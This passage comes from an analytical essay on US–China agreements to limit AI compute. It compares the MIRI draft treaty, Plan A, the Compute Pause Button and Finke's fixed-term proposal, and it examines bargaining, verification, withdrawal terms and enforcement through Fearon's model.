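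| Leaving | 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters | A breakdown leads to the destruction of new compute | Limits in the chips might still apply | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

### Why duration affects both problems

In Fearon's model, a deal lasts forever unless one side breaks it, so the two sides bargain over terms they expect to be permanent. A fixed duration makes the first negotiation less important, but the parties have to negotiate again when the deal expires.

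The earlier example of the freeze and the common cap shows how large these effects could be. The two deals differ by 0.4 a year for each side. At a discount rate of 10%, getting the preferred deal is worth 4 if it is permanent. If the deal lasts T years, the prize is

(x − y)(1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/r,

which is about 1.6 for a five-year deal. Each year of waiting costs the same as before, so the average wait shrinks in proportion to the prize. The table assumes that the limits lapse at the end of each term and that the two sides then go through the same kind of contest again.

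| Length of deal | Value of getting the preferred terms | Average wait before each deal | Share of time without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.7 | 5 months | 18% |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 12 months | 16% |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 19 months | 14% |
| 20 years | 3.5 | 26 months | 10% |
| Permanent | 4.0 | 30 months | Only the first 30 months |

Shorter agreements are reached sooner, but they leave the world without limits for more of the time, because the limits lapse while the parties negotiate the next agreement. Keeping the old limits in force during the talks would close those gaps, but it would also let the side that preferred the old limits refuse every change.

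A fixed term also weakens the threat of losing future cooperation. Under a permanent freeze, the leader in the example gains 0.7 a year. If the deal collapsed, it would instead lose 0.2 a year, so getting caught would reduce its payoff by 9 in present value. Just before a fixed term ends, the leader can gain only from the next negotiation, which is worth 3 to it, and getting caught would reduce its payoff by 5. If the follower would renew the deal whatever the leader had done, the leader would lose nothing by breaching it near the end. With a six-month detection lag, either side could cheat without penalty for the last quarter of a two-year term or the last tenth of a five-year one.

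States often accept these disadvantages. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains limited terms and planned renegotiation as a response to uncertainty about how an agreement's benefits will be distributed. A state that might do badly out of a deal risks less if it can renegotiate after a few years. But renegotiation takes time and effort, so states should plan it only when they expect to learn enough beforehand to justify it.

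This reasoning applies well to AI because American and Chinese officials may disagree about how fast Chinese chip production will grow, and that growth rate determines which country a freeze favours. A review after three years would let them correct a bad guess. But a government that expected the review to favour it would have reason to build chip factories in the meantime, so the agreement would have to cover those too.

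### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of experts. The run could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, so either country could stop such a run anywhere in the coalition. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

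The draft's terms favor the United States more than the draft suggests when it lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and members could keep running them. The largest publicly known training run used about 500 times the limit, so no Chinese developer could lawfully train a new model on that scale to catch up. American companies would lose the chance to extend their lead but could keep selling the best existing models. This is much closer to the freeze in the earlier example than to the common cap.

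The draft sets no national shares of chips either. A country with more chips could serve more customers with its existing models. The two powers could jointly limit the world's yearly chip production, but they would have to work out later how to divide the chips.

#### Gathering the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep large data centres where they were, under monitoring, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. In the United States, the government could take private chips for this purpose if it paid compensation.

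Gathering chips makes them easier to count and to disable if a member breaks the agreement. The commentary considers a more gradual timetable, starting with the largest sites, but warns that this would give states more time to hide smaller ones.

#### Restricting research

The draft's most unusual feature is its limits on research, which exist because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, in a little under six years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model as capable as today's largest. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

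The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into research that members must monitor and research that they must forbid. Funding, teaching or publishing research in the second category would also be forbidden. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

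The United States and China would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 relevant researchers, a number that might be manageable to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The draft also acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

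#### Two vetoes

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could add other members. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Many details, including the exact definition of an AI chip, would go into annexes that the parties have yet to write.

These vetoes would make the agreement hard to enforce. A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council first approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Under the same rule, each could presumably block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

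Enforcement would begin with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that failed, the council could require extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military force. That member would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council would review the action afterwards.

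This procedure could work against a small country that both powers wanted to restrain. If it were used against the United States or China, the other power would have much the same choices as it would without an agreement, though it would know more about where the chips were. The draft partly allows for this by having each power run its own verification effort and giving both powers everything the technical body learns.

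MIRI warns that even a few researchers moving to a country outside the agreement could greatly strengthen that country's AI program. To encourage countries to join, the coalition would offer new members access to its computing clusters and, for poorer countries, help with costs. It would deny chips to countries that stay out and could ban imports of their AI services. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined payments with trade restrictions.

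#### An agreement without an end date

The draft has no expiry date. Members would meet to review it every three years, but amendments would need the consent of both the United States and China, so the first training limits would stay in place until both agreed to change them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

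Neither side could weaken the limits alone, which helps enforcement. But a government that accepted a bad threshold or a weak inspection rule in the first negotiation could be stuck with it for decades, so Fearon's model would predict long negotiations before anyone signed.

The draft suggests that the limits might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and a consensus on their methods, and once the world has set up a closely monitored joint AI project. It leaves the details open. Both powers would have to agree that the conditions had been met, so either could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

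A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual wording in arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to a place under the council's control. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it pursued superintelligence.

These terms would make withdrawal unattractive for most countries, and the United States would give up more chips than anyone else. But a superpower that had decided to race would be very unlikely to hand over its data centres first. The draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several members renew their licences. Placing data centres in third countries would have a similar effect. Such measures would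 make later threats to leave less convincing, but would also make signing a much bigger decision.

#### Starting small

The draft's route to this agreement has six stages, which it presents as one hypothetical path:

1. The two powers make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and announce major training runs in advance.
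3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to make superintelligence safe.
6. The world develops it under continued supervision.

The dialogue and incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. Those stages require little sacrifice and postpone the argument over terms until the third, when verification will have improved. Fearon would expect bargaining to become difficult then. The staged approach may still help, because governments that have exchanged reports for several years will be less likely to misjudge each other's capabilities.

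The MIRI draft covers enforcement in far more detail than bargaining. It specifies how many days a state has to answer a complaint, but not how the powers would divide chip production or when they would lift the limits.

### Plan A

In AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The parties let AI advance to about the level of top human experts by 2035, then pause until 2040 to improve safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up slowly.

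*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a deal in which each country declares its compute and all new training pauses during long negotiations. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. This lets outsiders see which methods look dangerous, and a company gains little by racing to discover a new method because its rivals will learn it too.

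The pace would still seem very fast to anyone living through it. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

#### More chips, under watch

The MIRI draft would slow both algorithms and training runs, whereas Plan A lets the stock of chips grow and tries to make compute the main source of progress. Plan A favours compute because new data centres are hard to copy or hide, while published algorithms spread easily. Growth in the stock also makes hidden chips matter less. A covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

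*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that scaling up compute is good while countries cooperate, but that it requires precautions because the chips would be available for a race if the deal collapsed. The main precaution is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each power can destroy the other's compute if it accepts losing its own. The plan applies this to compute added after the deal.

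This rule would affect bargaining as well as enforcement. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 40, and that during the deal they grow to 400 and 300. If the deal then fails and both lose everything they have added, China falls from three-quarters of the American level back to two-fifths. Because China has more to lose in relative terms, it has more reason to comply, and the United States has a stronger position in every later dispute. However, China would keep the algorithms that American companies had published.

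*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a government might trigger the destruction of both countries' AI chip stocks for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the American economy came to depend on AI chips more than China's did, China could gain from destroying both stocks, and each side would see that before signing. The critique also notes that radar can show when a nuclear attack has begun, while experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A reader's comment on a critique from Forethought asks whether chip production should slow down as well.

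#### Disputes without a procedure

The scenario describes a dispute in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators consider it safe. American regulators want to ban it, because they assess models before release and a model that kept learning could change afterwards. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In general, practices become illegal if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think them unsafe.

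*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half a deal. It compares the result to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would. The paper says the gap is probably not an oversight, because any voting rule that suited the United States would probably displease China.

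One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought a deal with transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may well be true once a deal is in force, but the reply does not address the critic's harder point that governments may refuse to make their economies vulnerable to a rival before they know how disputes will be settled.

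Plan A has a detailed system for detecting and punishing a breach but leaves much of the bargaining until after the deal. Its governments would have to negotiate every time a company discovered an important new method. Each decision would affect only one method, so the stakes would usually be smaller than in the first negotiation over the MIRI draft. But the disputes would come quickly, and some would concern methods worth trillions of dollars.

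#### Who gains from the transparency

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A avoids the bargaining problem by giving China most of what it would want. Chinese companies would get access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks Washington would reject these concessions. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

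Plan A therefore resembles the common cap, while the MIRI draft resembles the freeze. Lifland calls the MIRI draft "Plan S" and names both plans as acceptable results of the talks that the AI Futures Project wants. The two powers could agree that either plan was better than racing and still spend years disputing which to adopt. This is almost exactly Fearon's bargaining problem.

The plan's author expects China to accept because it would otherwise fall further behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Chinese leaders may see no need for such an invasive agreement, because the American lead in AI is about eight months and China is ahead in other industries, including batteries and industrial robots. The plan's author accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more.

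Plan A has no ordinary withdrawal clause like the MIRI draft's, which requires 12 months' notice. Its main safeguard against withdrawal is that a country that leaves could have its new compute destroyed. The parties would have more to lose as they build more chips, so leaving should become harder over time. The 2035 pause would severely test the agreement, because both countries would have to stop just when further progress had become most valuable. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that a longer pause also raises the risk of a successful covert project, as in Gan's model.

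### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on the mechanisms a pause would need. They propose technical, traceability and regulatory measures. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on computation or need licences to run. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the user. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many reached the market.

They compare the system to taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, a licence could prevent a forbidden training run, while an audit could reveal one that got through. Governments could then fine the data centre or seize its chips. Prevention would matter a great deal for AI because, as Gan's model shows, there might be little time to respond once a breach had begun.

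The paper also proposes a method for updating the threshold. Experts would track how much compute a new model needed to reach a standard level of performance across a broad set of tests. If developers reached that level with a third of the compute, regulators could cut a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. With such a rule, governments would not have to negotiate every reduction, but they would still have to agree on the tests.

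The proposed pause is temporary, and limits built into chips could make it difficult to leave early. A chip with a fixed cap would remain capped after its government left the agreement, and one that needed a licence from abroad would stop working when the licence ran out. The MIRI draft mentions similar licences as a way to discourage withdrawal. However, much of the hardware does not exist yet, and a government would be reluctant to fill its data centres with chips that a rival could switch off.

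Al Ramiah and colleagues present their work as a complement to research on diplomacy and do not assume that governments have the will to use it. Their framework covers enforcement in depth but leaves the division of burdens to negotiators. Under a quota on chip production, for instance, negotiators would still have to decide which countries get the chips.

### A stronger agency, or certified countries

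A treaty could instead give more power to an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earlier version of the MIRI treaty had a more centralised body, the ISIA. Article X of that version lists members' own intelligence gathering as a key source of information for the agency, so even a strong agency would depend partly on what the United States and China chose to share.

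Smaller countries would have good reason to prefer an agency, because most have no spy satellites and could not check the two powers themselves. An agency with its own inspectors might also keep working when relations between the United States and China were bad. But the American government has rejected "global governance" of AI, and China would want assurance that the staff did not answer to the United States. Appointing the agency's head could take as much bargaining as setting the limit.

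An agency could also certify countries instead of monitoring every data centre itself. It would check that each government had adequate laws and inspectors, and members would trade in AI services and chips only with certified countries. This would cost much less and leave companies under their own countries' regulators. Decertification would be useful against a country that had failed to control its companies. But American or Chinese AI services would be far harder to refuse, so decertifying either power might hurt other countries more than the violator.

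Both designs clearly specify who verifies compliance, but they provide little detail on how to share the permitted compute. An agency also has no force of its own to use against a superpower that leaves the treaty.

### A fixed term, with the conditions to follow

Finke's July 2026 paper begins with how an agreement should end. It surveys earlier treaties and finds none that specifies conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would lapse. Most set a term or explain how one dissatisfied state can leave. The table gives some of Finke's examples.

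| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years | Several parties broke its terms or spirit, and Japan gave notice to end it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but members have accused each other of violations |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Later agreements replaced it |
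| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it a month before it ran out, Russia later suspended its participation, and it has now expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

The record of past arms treaties does not clearly favour long or short terms. New START's parties left renewal until the last month, as states might when each is holding out for the other to concede. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had an unlimited term, but the United States left it in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

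#### Choosing a condition

Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute limit by whether they track the real danger, are easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have worked before. These standards conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when that date arrives. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better but is much harder to measure.

Finke gives an example of a misleading measure. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for raising the limit, the parties would have raised it too soon.

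Finke therefore recommends that states impose the limit first and then settle the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. They would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could agree to extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first promised to study the problem and later made binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

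This arrangement would make bargaining easier because governments could sign without first agreeing on what would make AI safe, which experts still dispute. They would also learn during the first five years how the limit affected safety research.

#### Four months or twelve

A state could leave early if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete at the frontier. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

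The MIRI draft's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more warning, but it could be dangerously slow for a state facing a real threat from an outsider. If the outsider's largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would grow by about 70% in four months and by 400% in twelve. A state that could not leave in time might cheat instead, without notice. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

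Neither text specifies who would decide whether an event was extraordinary, so in practice each state would decide for itself, as the United States and North Korea did. The clause can make a departing government explain its decision publicly, but it can hardly stop a great power from leaving.

#### Who would control the new body

The organisation in Finke's plan would have a great deal of influence because it would write the first draft of the conditions for restarting large training runs. A small change in wording could decide which country's developers met them first. If the conditions required developers to explain a model's outputs in terms that people can understand, the country with the best researchers in that field could restart before the other. If they instead required models to resist attacks by outside testers, a different country might restart first.

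Finke suggests that the parties could appoint experts but gives no rule for choosing or removing them. Equal numbers of American and Chinese members could end in a tie, and both powers would compete to influence any neutral members. The plan gives the parties, not the organisation, the final say, which protects each state from a biased panel. However, five years of expert work could then end in the same disagreement between governments.

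Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless the powers agree to extend them, so a single power can end them by refusing every proposal. This gives more bargaining power to whichever side fears a race less. In the worked example, the common cap gives the leader 0.3 a year and the follower 0.7. If the cap lapsed, the leader would lose 0.5 a year and the follower 1.5. The leader could therefore probably insist on conditions that suited its own developers, and a leader that wanted to race would only have to wait for the limits to expire.

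The opposite default, as in the MIRI draft, would keep the limits in place until both sides agreed to change them. That would protect the follower from a sudden race, but it would also let a country that benefited from the limits keep them long after the danger had passed. Finke's variation would require agreement only from a chosen group of signatories, so fewer countries could block a decision. But if that group left out the United States or China, the excluded country would have a reason not to join in the first place.

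Both parties might find a gradual default easier to accept. If they failed to agree, the cap could rise by a fixed amount each year, pausing whenever inspectors found a breach. Neither side would then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate. A gradual rise would also avoid a rush at the end of the fifth year. If unrestricted training runs would have grown fivefold a year, the gap between them and the cap would be more than 3,000-fold after five years, and developers would have a strong reason to build data centres before the cap expired. Finke expects developers to prepare in this way and prefers gradual increases in the limit where the conditions are met.

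Finke's plan makes the first agreement easier by postponing the hardest bargaining until the fifth year. By then the parties will know more about AI and about how well the limit has held. But in Gan's example, a pause became impossible to enforce after about 19 months. An early review in the second year would let the parties tighten inspections or cap the stock of chips before that happened.
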